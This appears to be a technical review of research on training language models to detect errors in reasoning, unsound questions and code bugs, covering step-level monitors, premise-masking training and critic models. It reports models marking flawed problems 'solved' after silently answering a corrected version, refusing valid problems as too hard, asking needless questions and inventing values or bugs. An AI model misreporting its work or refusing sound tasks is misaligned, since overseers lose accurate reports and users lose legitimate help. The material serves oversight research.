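The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 9.86% in Pass@1 across eight comparisons. The average absolute gain is about 1.5 percentage points. Nearly half of the headline figure comes from Qwen2.5-3B on AIME25, where Pass@1 rose from 2.03% to 2.76%. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, that is an increase from 39 to 53 correct attempts out of 1,920. The gain on AMC23 is more convincing, with about 120 more correct attempts out of 2,560.

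Wang, Gao and Ke attribute the drop in Pass@5 on AIME24 to sampling variance. If they are right, sampling variance could also explain some of the smaller gains.

The cause of the improvement is also in some doubt. The MR-RLVR models had an extra stage of training, and the paper doesn't include a control that received the same amount of extra training on answer checking. It also doesn't report separate results for the two tasks, so the gains could come from filling blanks, from reordering, or simply from more practice on clean solutions. In smaller runs on the DeepSeek model, with 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, Pass@1 on AIME24 hardly changed, while Pass@8 rose by about three to four points. The team interprets the 1,000-sample run as showing that the exercises gave the model a wider range of good attempts without making any single attempt more reliable.

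All these figures measure problem solving. The paper says the results show a better ability to "generate and verify correct solutions", but it does not test whether the trained models can find an error in a flawed solution. It also suggests that the mistakes models make when filling blanks could be used in error-correction exercises, which it leaves to future work.

An earlier method had similar benefits without reinforcement learning. *ClozeMath* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) hides the equations in a solution, leaves the words in place, and trains a model to predict the equations alongside ordinary next-word training. It hides every equation at first, then reveals them one at a time, starting with the first. If the blank is in step 3 of the pencil solution, all the later equations are still hidden, so the model can't find 180 by looking ahead to "180 × 20".

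With DeepSeek-Math-7B, this raised accuracy on grade-school problems to 74.22%, from 71.79% for the same setup without the equation exercise. Hiding random stretches of text instead lowered accuracy slightly, to 71.19%. Pham and colleagues think random blanks do harm because they break up the logic of the surrounding text. They too measured only problem solving.

### Does completion teach checking?

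Training on completion may help a model check reasoning because both tasks require understanding how steps depend on each other. To restore "240 − 60 = 180", a model has to work out that "the rest" means the pencils left over after step 2. If it can do this for a hidden step, it can also work out what a visible step should contain. When its version disagrees with the solver's, at least one of them is wrong. Reordering seems even closer to checking because it requires knowing which earlier results each step uses, and a common error is to rely on something the solver has not yet established.

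The method is also practical because it can turn existing solutions into many exercises without anyone labeling errors, and it works on proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check.

One argument against completion exercises is that they leave out most of what makes checking difficult. The exercise marks the gap, whereas a checker has to find the faulty step among many sound ones. Every exercise also contains a gap, so the model never practices deciding that nothing is wrong.

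A more serious problem is that completion rewards the model for trusting the surrounding text, even when that text contains an error. If the flawed pencil solution got into the training data with step 3 hidden, the model would be rewarded for restoring 160, which fits step 5, but not for writing 180. A checker should instead treat the mismatch between 180 and 160 as evidence of an error.

A checker of partial reasoning can't see later steps, so a model that learned to fill in hidden steps by looking at the ones after them may do much worse when given only a prefix.

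Finally, training rewards the model for repairing the gap, not for reporting it. A model that notices a problem may not act on it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models often expressed doubt early about questions with a missing premise but still failed to stop and decline to answer.

The disagreement is over whether a model that can predict the right step will compare its prediction with the step actually written. Completion training may give the model the knowledge it needs for that comparison, but does not reward making it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the model will learn to check. It found that training a model to produce solutions did not make it better at verifying its own solutions, while training it to verify did make it better at producing them. Filling blanks is narrower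 than writing whole solutions, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that better generation cannot be taken as evidence of better checking.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources by running ProcessBench on a model before and after MR-RLVR's first stage, and on a control model given the same amount of training on something else. *StepBench* (2026), a benchmark of real-world procedures, would also work, because it tests missing-step recovery, reordering and detection of incorrect steps on the same 6,885 procedures. A researcher could train a model on the first two tasks and see whether it improves on the third.

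### When the model has to find the gap

Some of these objections apply to how MR-RLVR sets its exercises rather than to completion in general. Language models tend to overlook deleted steps, but a different exercise can train them to notice. *Mind the Gap* (2025) removes one to three steps from complete mathematical solutions without marking where, and trains a model, CoT-Bridge, to find the gaps and write the missing steps. About a fifth of the training solutions are intact, so the model also learns when to leave a solution alone.

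On held-out solutions, 78.0% of the gaps that CoT-Bridge reported were real, and it found 78.4% of all the gaps. For Qwen2.5-72B, a general model about ten times larger with no such training, the figures were 34.0% and 33.6%.

The paper also trained a version that is told where each gap is, as in MR-RLVR. To test it as a detector, the team had it write a filling between every pair of neighboring steps, then filtered the fillings with a text-similarity threshold. At the threshold with the highest precision, only 24.8% of the reported gaps were real, and recall was 59.2%. This is the most direct evidence for the objection that a model can learn to fill gaps without learning where they are. The comparison is a little unfair because this version had no chance to learn when to leave a space unfilled, and the filter is crude. Still, the result suggests that training has to include finding the gap.

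However, the results concern missing steps, not wrong ones. A program made the test gaps the same way as the training gaps, and the remaining steps came from solutions that the team treated as complete and sound. CoT-Bridge could be excellent at detecting that a solution has skipped the calculation of 180 and still fail to detect the error when the solver writes 160 instead.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to error detection by showing the model the wrong step. Each training example contains some correct steps, a wrong step, and two possible continuations, one that corrects the error and one that builds on it. Training makes the correction more likely relative to the other continuation. After "240 − 60 = 160", for example, the model should be more likely to write "that should be 180" than "160 × 20 cents = $32". Unlike ordinary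 completion, this rewards the model for treating the preceding step as possibly wrong. However, every example in this part of the training contains an error, so the loss does not directly penalize the model for flagging correct steps.

### Turning prediction into detection

Another approach is to have a program measure how far a model's prediction is from the actual step, rather than relying on the model to compare them. The same reasoning has led to proposals to train overseers by having them predict the outputs of experiments.

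*Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to teams of language-model agents that take turns working on a question. Its system, MASC, is designed to work on partial reasoning. It scores each step as soon as an agent produces it, using only the question and the earlier steps.

MASC does not predict the text of the next step. It predicts the step's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The process has three parts:

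1. An encoder computes embeddings for the question, the agents' role descriptions and all the outputs so far.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which training leaves unchanged, reads these embeddings. A small trained layer turns its output into x̂ₜ, the predicted embedding of step t.
3. The acting agent writes step t, the encoder computes its actual embedding xₜ, and the program measures the squared distance between xₜ and x̂ₜ.

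The history is essential because faulty and normal steps looked much alike when Shen and colleagues compared them in isolation. In one group of runs, the average faulty step was 0.25 from the average normal step, while the normal steps had a spread of 1.45.

The history is also short at the start of a run, when many errors occur. MASC therefore learns a prototype vector p, which represents a typical normal step. During training, it updates p with a weighted combination of its own predictions from normal runs. The training loss for a run of T steps is

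L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + λ(1/T) Σₜ (1 − cos(x̂ₜ, p))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the second term pulls the predictions toward the typical step. The number λ sets the strength of the pull. With little history to go on, the system then predicts something fairly ordinary. When the agents are at work, each step gets a suspicion score:

s(t) = α‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + β(1 − cos(x̂ₜ, p))

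where α and β are fixed weights. The actual step, xₜ, appears only in the first term. The second compares the prediction with the prototype, and MASC makes the prediction before the agent has written anything. After the same history, an excellent step and a disastrous one get exactly the same second term. It can show that a run has reached an unusual point, but not whether the next step is any good. The prototype probably does most of its useful work during training, by improving the early predictions. Removing it did make detection worse, especially in the early steps.

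### What MASC's results can support

Shen and colleagues tested MASC on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains logs from teams of agents that failed to answer real-world questions. Some logs come from a single hand-built system and the rest from teams that an algorithm assembled. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the decisive error in each log, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which uses the same data, counts 184 failed runs.

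The table shows results when the detector is not given the right answer to the question. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the detector picks out the decisive error.

| Detector | Hand-built: AUROC | Hand-built: step accuracy | Algorithm-built: AUROC | Algorithm-built: step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted step by step | 0.507 | 14.3% | 0.304 | 8.6% |
| BERT classifier | 0.729 | 13.8% | 0.672 | 13.7% |
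| Language-model classifier | 0.658 | 19.0% | 0.654 | 17.0% |
| MASC | 0.778 | 20.8% | 0.756 | 21.7% |

MASC ranked steps better than the two classifiers, even though they had trained on labeled errors. But with an AUROC of 0.778, about six of the other 29 steps in a 30-step run with one decisive error would typically look more suspicious than the error. This is consistent with MASC's step accuracy of about one in five. Its lead over the language-model classifier on the hand-built system is also only 1.8 points, or fewer than three runs.

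Each log has one labeled error, but Zhang and colleagues note that several agents may make mistakes in the same run. If MASC flags a real mistake that was not decisive, the test counts it as a false alarm. Because every run failed, the test also can't measure how often MASC would interrupt a team that was doing well.

It is also unclear how the training could have used only normal runs, as the paper says it did. The team trained on 20% of the benchmark's runs, or about 37, and all of these contain an error. The paper doesn't say whether the team removed the faulty steps first. Removing them would have required the labels that MASC supposedly doesn't need, while leaving them in would have taught MASC to treat some errors as normal behavior.

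MASC's AUROC fell to about 0.69 on the hand-built system and 0.70 on the others when the detector was given the right answer to the question. This is especially puzzling because knowing the answer should make mistakes easier to find. The test is small, so the drop may be partly chance, but it would also make sense if MASC mainly detects odd-looking text and makes little use of information about what is correct.

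MASC also passes suspicious steps to a correction agent, which is told that the step may be wrong and can either confirm or revise it. On grade-school mathematics, this raised average accuracy across three kinds of team from 87.10% to 89.56%. Accuracy instead fell to 86.24% when the prompted detector chose which steps to send, and to 86.25% when the language-model classifier chose them. Sending the wrong steps for correction can evidently lower accuracy. The gain is indirect evidence that MASC selects steps well, since final accuracy also depends on what the correction agent does with them.

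### Unusual steps and wrong steps

MASC flags a step when it differs from what usually happens, whether or not the step is valid. In failed runs, unusual steps are often invalid too. An agent that loses track of the question or misuses a tool will produce text that does not fit the history. But MASC can also flag a valid step because it is unusual, or miss an invalid one that looks typical.

Suppose a team of agents has to find out when a museum closes on Sundays. One agent finds the museum's website, and another reads the closing time from it. If the page is two years old, the second agent's report is wrong, but it looks like any other report of a closing time. If the second agent instead notices the date, rejects the page and asks for a new search, that is the best step in the run. It may still get a high suspicion score, because most normal runs contain nothing like it.

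Small errors are especially hard for MASC to detect because it compares embeddings and doesn't check the arithmetic. A general text encoder is likely to give "The rest is 240 − 60 = 160 pencils" nearly the same embedding as the correct sentence with 180, so both would be about equally far from the prediction.

More training data would not entirely solve this. If most teams trust the first web page they find, a predictor trained on their runs will learn to treat that as normal and checking a second source as unusual.

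Some tests overstate how useful familiarity is for detecting errors. StepBench creates its incorrect steps by taking a step from another procedure in the same category. The borrowed step is out of place as well as wrong, so a model can find it by checking whether it fits the procedure. To test whether a detector recognizes errors, a benchmark also needs wrong steps that look routine and correct steps that look strange.

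## Judging whether a question is sound

The checkers described so far look for faults only in the solver's work, but the question can also be faulty. Without the number of boxes, the pencil problem reads: "A shop buys boxes of 20 pencils. It sells a quarter of the pencils at 30 cents each and the rest at 20 cents each. How much money does it take in?" A solver that begins "Assume the shop buys 10 boxes" can do all the arithmetic correctly and get $45. The fault exists before the first step, so a checker that judges the question can catch it earlier than one that judges steps.

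Judging an agent's questions is a different skill from checking its reasoning steps. Agents split tasks into sub-questions, ask users for clarification and, in some training methods, write their own practice problems. If an agent with the incomplete pencil problem asks what color the pencils are, its run is already going wrong, although it has not stated anything false. A question is neither true nor false, so a checker has to estimate how much the reply would help, usually before there is a reply.

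Research on the first skill is much further along, partly because a program can produce unsound questions in bulk by damaging sound ones.

### Premise masking

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, train small models to notice missing information. They call the method GRIL and make its exercises as follows:

1. A program splits a mathematics problem into sentences and lists those that contain a digit, leaving out the question itself.
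2. It deletes one of the listed sentences at random.
3. A language model judges whether the rest is still solvable.
4. If the verdict is "unsolvable", the program labels the deleted sentence essential and keeps the damaged problem for training. If the verdict is "solvable", it labels the sentence redundant.

Deleting either of the first two sentences of the pencil problem makes it unsolvable. If the problem also included the sentence "The shop has 3 employees", deleting it would change nothing, so the right label would be "redundant".

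Training uses damaged and intact problems in equal numbers and allows up to four turns on each. If the model replies "insufficient information" to a damaged problem, the program supplies the missing sentence and the model tries to solve the completed problem. If it gives an answer instead, the program tells it that the answer is incorrect and to try again. The reward for a damaged problem is

R = 0.3 · r_base · 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 · r_correct · [1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0]

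where n is the number of turns the model used before asking. For an intact problem it is

R = r_correct · [1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0] − 2 · [1 if the model asked needlessly, otherwise 0]

Suppose r_base and r_correct are both 1. A model that asks immediately and then solves the problem gets 1, and one that wastes a turn before asking gets 0.85. A model that asks a needless question and then answers correctly gets −1.

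With these values, the model should rarely ask first. Suppose it would otherwise answer first and ask only if the program rejects the answer. Asking first gains 0.15 if the problem is damaged and loses 2 if it is intact. If P is the model's estimate of the chance that the problem is damaged, asking first is better only when 0.15P > 2(1 − P), or when P is above about 0.93. Answering first loses little when the problem is damaged because a rejected answer is a strong hint that something is missing. Real users seldom give that hint, since someone who forgot to mention the number of boxes may not know that $45 is wrong.

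### How a wrong verdict corrupts the label

The labels are only as good as the solvability verdicts in step 3, which can be wrong in two ways.

Suppose the pencil problem also contains the sentence "The 240 pencils fill one shelf." The problem is then still solvable after its first sentence is deleted. If the judging model overlooks the 240 and calls the problem unsolvable, the sound question enters training labeled as damaged. A solver that correctly answers $54 is marked wrong and gets no reward, while one that asks for more information gets the detection reward.

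The judging model can also fill a gap with its own assumption and call an unsolvable problem solvable, which is the same error the training is meant to correct. The program then labels an essential sentence redundant and drops the problem from the missing-premise examples. The problems lost this way are probably those whose gaps are easiest to fill by assumption, so the remaining ones are easier than they should be. If a researcher reused the "redundant" cases as intact problems, the harm would be greater, because training would then penalize a model for correctly asking for the missing information.

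Qiu and colleagues had people check a random sample of the problems but report no error rate. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar filter with human labels on 556 problems and reports a precision of 94.4%, so about one in eighteen of the problems the filter passed as unanswerable could be answered. If the same rate holds for the paper's 120,000 training problems, about 6,700 are mislabeled.

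*Pause or Fabricate?* uses the same procedure to create its training and test problems, so a model that has learned the judging model's mistakes would also get credit for them on the test.

### What premise masking taught the models

The table gives results on 865 damaged grade-school problems. Detection is the share of problems the model identifies as incomplete, and success is the share it goes on to solve. The warning is a sentence in the prompt saying that information may be missing. Imitation means training on written example dialogues about the same problems.

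| Model | Measure | Untrained | With a warning | Imitation | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Detection | 4.6% | 45.7% | 64.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Success | 1.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Detection | 28.0% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Success | 20.6% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Detection | 52.6% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Success | 41.3% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 72.8% |

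For the two larger models, a warning produces most of the gain in detection without training. Qwen2.5-3B detects slightly more gaps when trained by imitation than with GRIL. GRIL has a more consistent advantage in success rate, but partly because it also improves the models' mathematics. On intact grade-school problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 69.7%. Success rates therefore overstate how much the models learned about judging questions.

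Qiu and colleagues also measured how much a model writes after it first expresses doubt. An earlier study of missing premises had found that reasoning models often express doubt but keep writing anyway. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the share of text written after the first doubt fell from 63% to 27%. On another set, Formula, it fell only from 43% to 40% even though detection rose from 30% to 99%, so a model can evidently learn to detect unsound questions without learning to stop early.

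To measure false alarms, the team mixed complete and incomplete problems in equal numbers. The smallest model's recall rose from 0.419 to 0.861 and its precision from 0.951 to 0.961, which Qiu and colleagues take as evidence that it did not become overly cautious. But precision can rise even when a model rejects more good questions. With equal numbers of each kind, the share of good questions it rejects is

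recall × (1 − precision)/precision

The smallest model's rate of wrongly rejecting sound questions rose from about 2.2% to 3.5%, while Qwen2.5-3B's fell from about 2.5% to 1.7%. Even 3.5% is a lot when most questions are sound. If only one question in a hundred were incomplete, about four in five of the smallest model's rejections would be wrong.

### Asking, answering conditionally or abstaining

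GRIL accepts only one kind of response to an incomplete question, while ACA-RL, the method of Tong and colleagues, distinguishes five and rewards three. The examples in the table are possible replies to the pencil problem with the number of boxes left out.

| Response | Example | Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the premise | "How many boxes did the shop buy?" | 1.0 | 100 |
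| Answer conditionally | "$4.50 for each box it bought" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstain | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 | 50 |
| State an assumption | "Assuming 10 boxes, $45" | −0.3 | 25 |
| Invent a value silently | "$54" | −1.0 | 0 |

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the values express a preference. One could reasonably prefer the conditional answer to the question, since it lets a user who knows the number of boxes finish the calculation.

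ACA-RL also damages questions in more subtle ways. A language model graphs how the solution depends on each condition, then picks a condition that the answer needs. It may delete a number, make a relationship vague, or narrow a definition. It then rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally, and a filter checks that the problem has become unanswerable. One original problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of any positive integer n and applies this definition to 11. The damaged version defines [n] only for n below 10, which excludes 11. No sentence is missing, and a model that overlooks this limit will give the usual answer.

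The team generated 120,000 such problems for training and built a separate test set of 274, which human experts verified. They compared ACA-RL with ordinary training on answerable problems and with training that rewards only "I don't know" on unanswerable ones. For Qwen3-8B, the average test scores were 8.7 for ordinary training, 48.7 for "I don't know" training and 51.7 for ACA-RL. For Qwen3-14B, they were 5.3, 49.4 and 57.2.

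A model that abstained on every test question would score 50, and so would one that asked the ideal question half the time and invented an answer the other half. The averages can't show how often ACA-RL's models still make up values. ACA-RL's lead over "I don't know" training is small on the 8-billion-parameter model, and it depends on a scale that ranks asking above abstaining. Training and testing both used that scale, with a GPT model assigning responses to categories. Human raters agreed with 95% to 98% of the GPT model's labels on sampled responses, which supports the labels but not the scores that Tong and colleagues attached to them.

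Training on more unanswerable problems had a price. In smaller runs, Tong and colleagues varied the share of training problems that lacked a premise:

| Share with a missing premise | Missing-premise score | Grade-school accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% |

Refusing a sound question lowers accuracy as much as answering it wrongly, so these refusals may explain only part of the ten-point drop.

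One side result suggests that models can recognize many unanswerable questions without this training. On UMWP, another team's set of unanswerable word problems, the ordinarily trained 8-billion-parameter model had a behavior score of only 8.8. But it replied "I don't know" to 74% of the problems when the prompt ended with a sentence inviting that reply.

### Recognizing a flaw without objecting

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between recognizing a flawed question when asked and objecting to it unprompted. About 100 students contributed science questions with natural errors, such as contradictory data or a false premise. The resulting benchmark, FaultyScience, has more than 15,000 questions, and its test set has 1,000 that two annotators independently judged faulty.

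One question asks for a classifier's F1 score, given an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% and a recall of 85% on balanced data. GPT-4 answered 0.874, which is what the formula gives. But on balanced data, that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%, so the three figures can't all be right. When asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 pointed out the contradiction.

The table shows how often each model recognized the flaw when given only the question, when also told to state any issue that prevented an answer, and when asked directly whether there was an issue.

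| Model | Question only | With a hint | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates what the models can detect. Every question in the test set is faulty, so a model that always reports an issue would score 100%, and a prompt that asks about issues may encourage it to report one. But the GPT-4 example shows that some of the gap is real, because the model identified the exact contradiction it had previously ignored.

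Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model spotted the flaw in the question only when asked. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

They then trained Qwen2.5-72B to begin each response with a marker that means either "diagnose" or "answer". For every training question, they collected the model's own diagnosis and its own ordinary answer, and trained it on both. The loss for one question is

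L = L_diagnose + 0.6 · L_answer

where each term adds the loss on the marker to the average loss on the text that follows. This counts the choice of marker separately, so it doesn't get lost among hundreds of other words. After training, the model objected properly to 67.8% of faulty questions without a hint, up from 10.8%.

However, this training does little to teach the model to tell faulty questions from sound ones. The training questions all come from the faulty set, and each appears with both markers. If p is the probability of "diagnose", the marker part of the loss is −log p − 0.6 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/1.6 = 0.625 for every question. Consistent with this, a version trained on GPT outputs chose "diagnose" for 54% of the faulty questions, but also for 32% of ordinary questions about causation and 20% of hard science questions. After choosing "diagnose" for an ordinary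 question, it often answered anyway. It gave a diagnosis instead of an answer to about 13% of the causation questions and none of the science ones.

### When the report says "solved"

The models in FaultyScience are old by 2026 standards. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models, including several released that year, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid version and an impossible one that differs in a single value or assumption. Two independent numerical solvers had to agree on the answer to every valid problem, and they also confirmed that the flawed versions were physically impossible. Each model had to end its reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if it ended with "cannot solve" or withheld an answer.

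Without being warned that problems might be flawed, the models rejected between 2 and 30 of the 30 impossible versions. GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30. Models that solved more valid problems did not always reject more impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems but rejected 7 of the impossible versions, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

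In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Under the loads, the left end should lift by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the model of the beam, disregarded it, calculated the lift and marked the problem "solved".

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems, mostly in this way. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem, but reported the original as solved. A program reading only the status would miss the correction, which an engineer could see in the full reply. Eight of the 12 failures came from the beam problems, where ignoring one gauge is a natural repair, so the pattern may be less common in other problems. AI raters decided whether each reply stated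 the flaw, and no human expert has checked their labels. However, the numbers in the replies support the finding that the models answered corrected problems.

Yang and Wang retested four models and changed only the reporting format. Instead of "cannot solve", the models could choose "flawed", name the type of defect and give a reason. The table compares the two formats in runs from the same period. A quota limit left 16 comparable pairs for Sonnet 5.

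| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, models rejected unsound problems much more often, but three of the four solved fewer valid ones. Most of these losses were wrong answers rather than false alarms, where a model rejects a valid problem. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each went from no false alarms to two, Sonnet 5.5 went from one to none, and Opus 5 had none in either format. The change did slightly more harm than good for Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected nearly all the unsound problems.

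Rejection rates also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with the original format, but only 12 in the retest. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the provider had changed the model or the model's behavior varies that much. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a model will reject bad questions.

Testing a model on the valid version of each problem also helps distinguish detection from refusals that only look like it. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, and its stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. If the test had included only flawed problems, the model would have appeared to detect a third of them.

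Models can also waste a user's time with needless questions. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, gave five reasoning models complete and incomplete problems. The models asked for clarification on about 25% of the incomplete problems unprompted, and on about 50% when the prompt told them to ask if necessary. On complete problems from the harder of two sources, they asked needless questions 2% to 4% of the time unprompted and 4% to 8% with the same instruction, depending on the model. The models were especially bad at noticing when a problem contained no question. Given only statements like "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute", DeepSeek-R1 asked what the user wanted less than 5% of the time.

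### Rating the questions an agent asks

A checker that rates an agent's questions has no simple label to learn from, comparable to "solvable" or "unsolvable". Researchers have mostly needed such ratings as rewards for training an agent to ask better questions, and they have used three kinds of score.

The simplest way to judge a question is to ask a language model. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a judge model gives each clarifying question a 1 or a 0 after considering its relevance, clarity and specificity, among other criteria. *RISE* (2025) has GPT-4o compare ways of splitting a question into sub-questions by whether they avoid redundancy, stay close to the original, follow a logical order and serve its goal. A question can satisfy all of these criteria and still miss the information that matters. For example, if a problem about pencils omits the number of boxes, "Were any of the pencils sold at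 a discount?" is clear, specific and relevant, but the reply wouldn't reveal that number.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies a judge to practice problems that a model writes for itself. The reward for a problem is the product of two scores:

R = R_solve × R_guide

If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a solvable problem, R_solve is 1 − s, so harder problems receive a higher reward. R_solve alone could reward a problem for being convoluted. R_guide therefore measures whether the problem is relevant to one that the solver has not yet solved, and whether its wording is clear and free of redundant premises. The team developed this rubric by reading generated problems during a long test run and adding instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The judge is a prompted copy of the initial solver and is not trained to judge problems.

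A second kind of score uses a gap that the researchers created. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes information from a question, lists the missing points and has a judge record which of them the model's questions cover. This method is the most similar to premise masking, and it would give the question about discounts no credit. It works only when someone knows what is missing. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, includes a test that needs less knowledge. Before rating a clarifying question, the judge tries to answer it from the task description alone, and counts it as redundant if it can.

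An available answer can count for or against a question, depending on whom the agent is asking. Asking a user is wasteful if the agent already has the answer. A sub-question for a search engine is useful only if the search can answer it, so *SubSearch* (2026) rewards sub-questions for being answerable, and also for how well they cover and split the original question as a set. A checker trained on one of these situations could easily mark down good questions in the other.

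The third approach is to measure the effect of the reply. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores a clarifying question by how much the reply raises a model's probability of the correct answer, y*. In simplified notation:

gain = log p(y* | conversation with the reply) − log p(y* | conversation without it)

If the reply that the shop bought 12 boxes raises the probability of "$54" from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is log 8, or about 2.1. If the reply is that the pencils are blue, the probability stays near 0.1 and the gain is about zero. The model that supplies the probabilities is frozen during training because the scores could otherwise drift as the agent changes. The method requires no human ratings of questions, but it requires the correct answer and the reply, neither of which a checker overseeing live work usually has.

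The gain measures promise, so it has the same weakness as rollout labels. A sensible question gets no credit if the user's reply is unhelpful or if the frozen model can't use the information. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) is even stricter, rewarding the quality of clarification only when the final answer is correct. This avoids rewarding misleading exchanges, but it also gives no credit for an excellent question followed by an arithmetic error.

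Useful sub-questions can also make a solver dependent on them. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a solver did better when its prompt included sub-questions from a trained model. But when the solver also trained with these sub-questions, it came to rely on them and stopped improving.

The best source of human ratings is *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), which has about 5,000 hand-annotated questions about arguments rather than agents' work. A good question exposes an assumption that the argument depends on. The paper also compared automatic scoring methods, and the one that best matched human judgment gave a language model the annotated questions as a reference.

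A 2025 competition on the same task scored questions more crudely. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes a program that found the most similar annotated question and copied its label if the similarity was at least 0.6. Human raters judged the remaining questions. Relying on similar wording is risky here, as it was for the detector that compared embeddings of steps. "Did the trial include patients over 65?" and "Did the trial include patients under 65?" would probably get nearly the same embedding, but only one may expose the weak point in an argument about treating the elderly.

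The evidence for this second skill is thin. Most of these methods train the agent that asks and use a fixed model or formula to rate its questions. Better answers afterwards show that the ratings were useful as rewards, but not that a model can learn to recognize a bad question from another agent partway through its work. A direct test could use the damaged questions and lists of missing points from *When and What to Ask*. Researchers could collect clarifying questions from several agents, hide the lists from the checker, and measure how often it ranks a question that covers a missing point above one that doesn't.

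## Training critics to write useful criticism

A low score for step 3 of the pencil solution shows where to look, but a solver or human reviewer also needs to know what is wrong there. A written critique can explain this by giving advice along with a verdict. A program can check the verdict against an answer key but can't check the advice that way, and most of the difficulty in training critics is finding a reward for the advice. Researchers have asked people to rank critiques, measured whether the solver does better after reading them, and trained a second model to check whether the flaws described in the critiques exist.

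### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques as early as 2022. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reads a programming question and a finished answer, then comments on quoted pieces of the code.

They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the model trains to please the reward model. This works badly if the people don't know where the bugs are. They may be unable to tell whether a confident comment about an obscure library is true, and they can't mark a critique down for missing a bug that they have missed too. The team therefore had contractors plant the bugs:

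1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes it as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule.
3. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the code together with their own description.

Raters agreed with each other more often when they knew of a specific bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than human raters judged that comparison.

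On code with planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time. The second figure is the better guide to real use, because CriticGPT trained mostly on planted bugs and learned to skip some kinds of error that were rare among them. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer, but they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the library in question. McAleese and colleagues say that other people could surely do better than the model.

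CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The more comments a critique contains, the more likely it is to mention the real bug, but also to include a false claim. If each comment had an independent 20% chance of being false, a critique with two comments would contain a false one 36% of the time, and a critique with five would contain one 67% of the time. To control the trade-off, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

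reward-model score + w × number of comments

A larger w produces longer critiques that miss fewer errors but include more made-up ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value of w is best for training an assistant, because finding out would require repeating the whole training process for each value.
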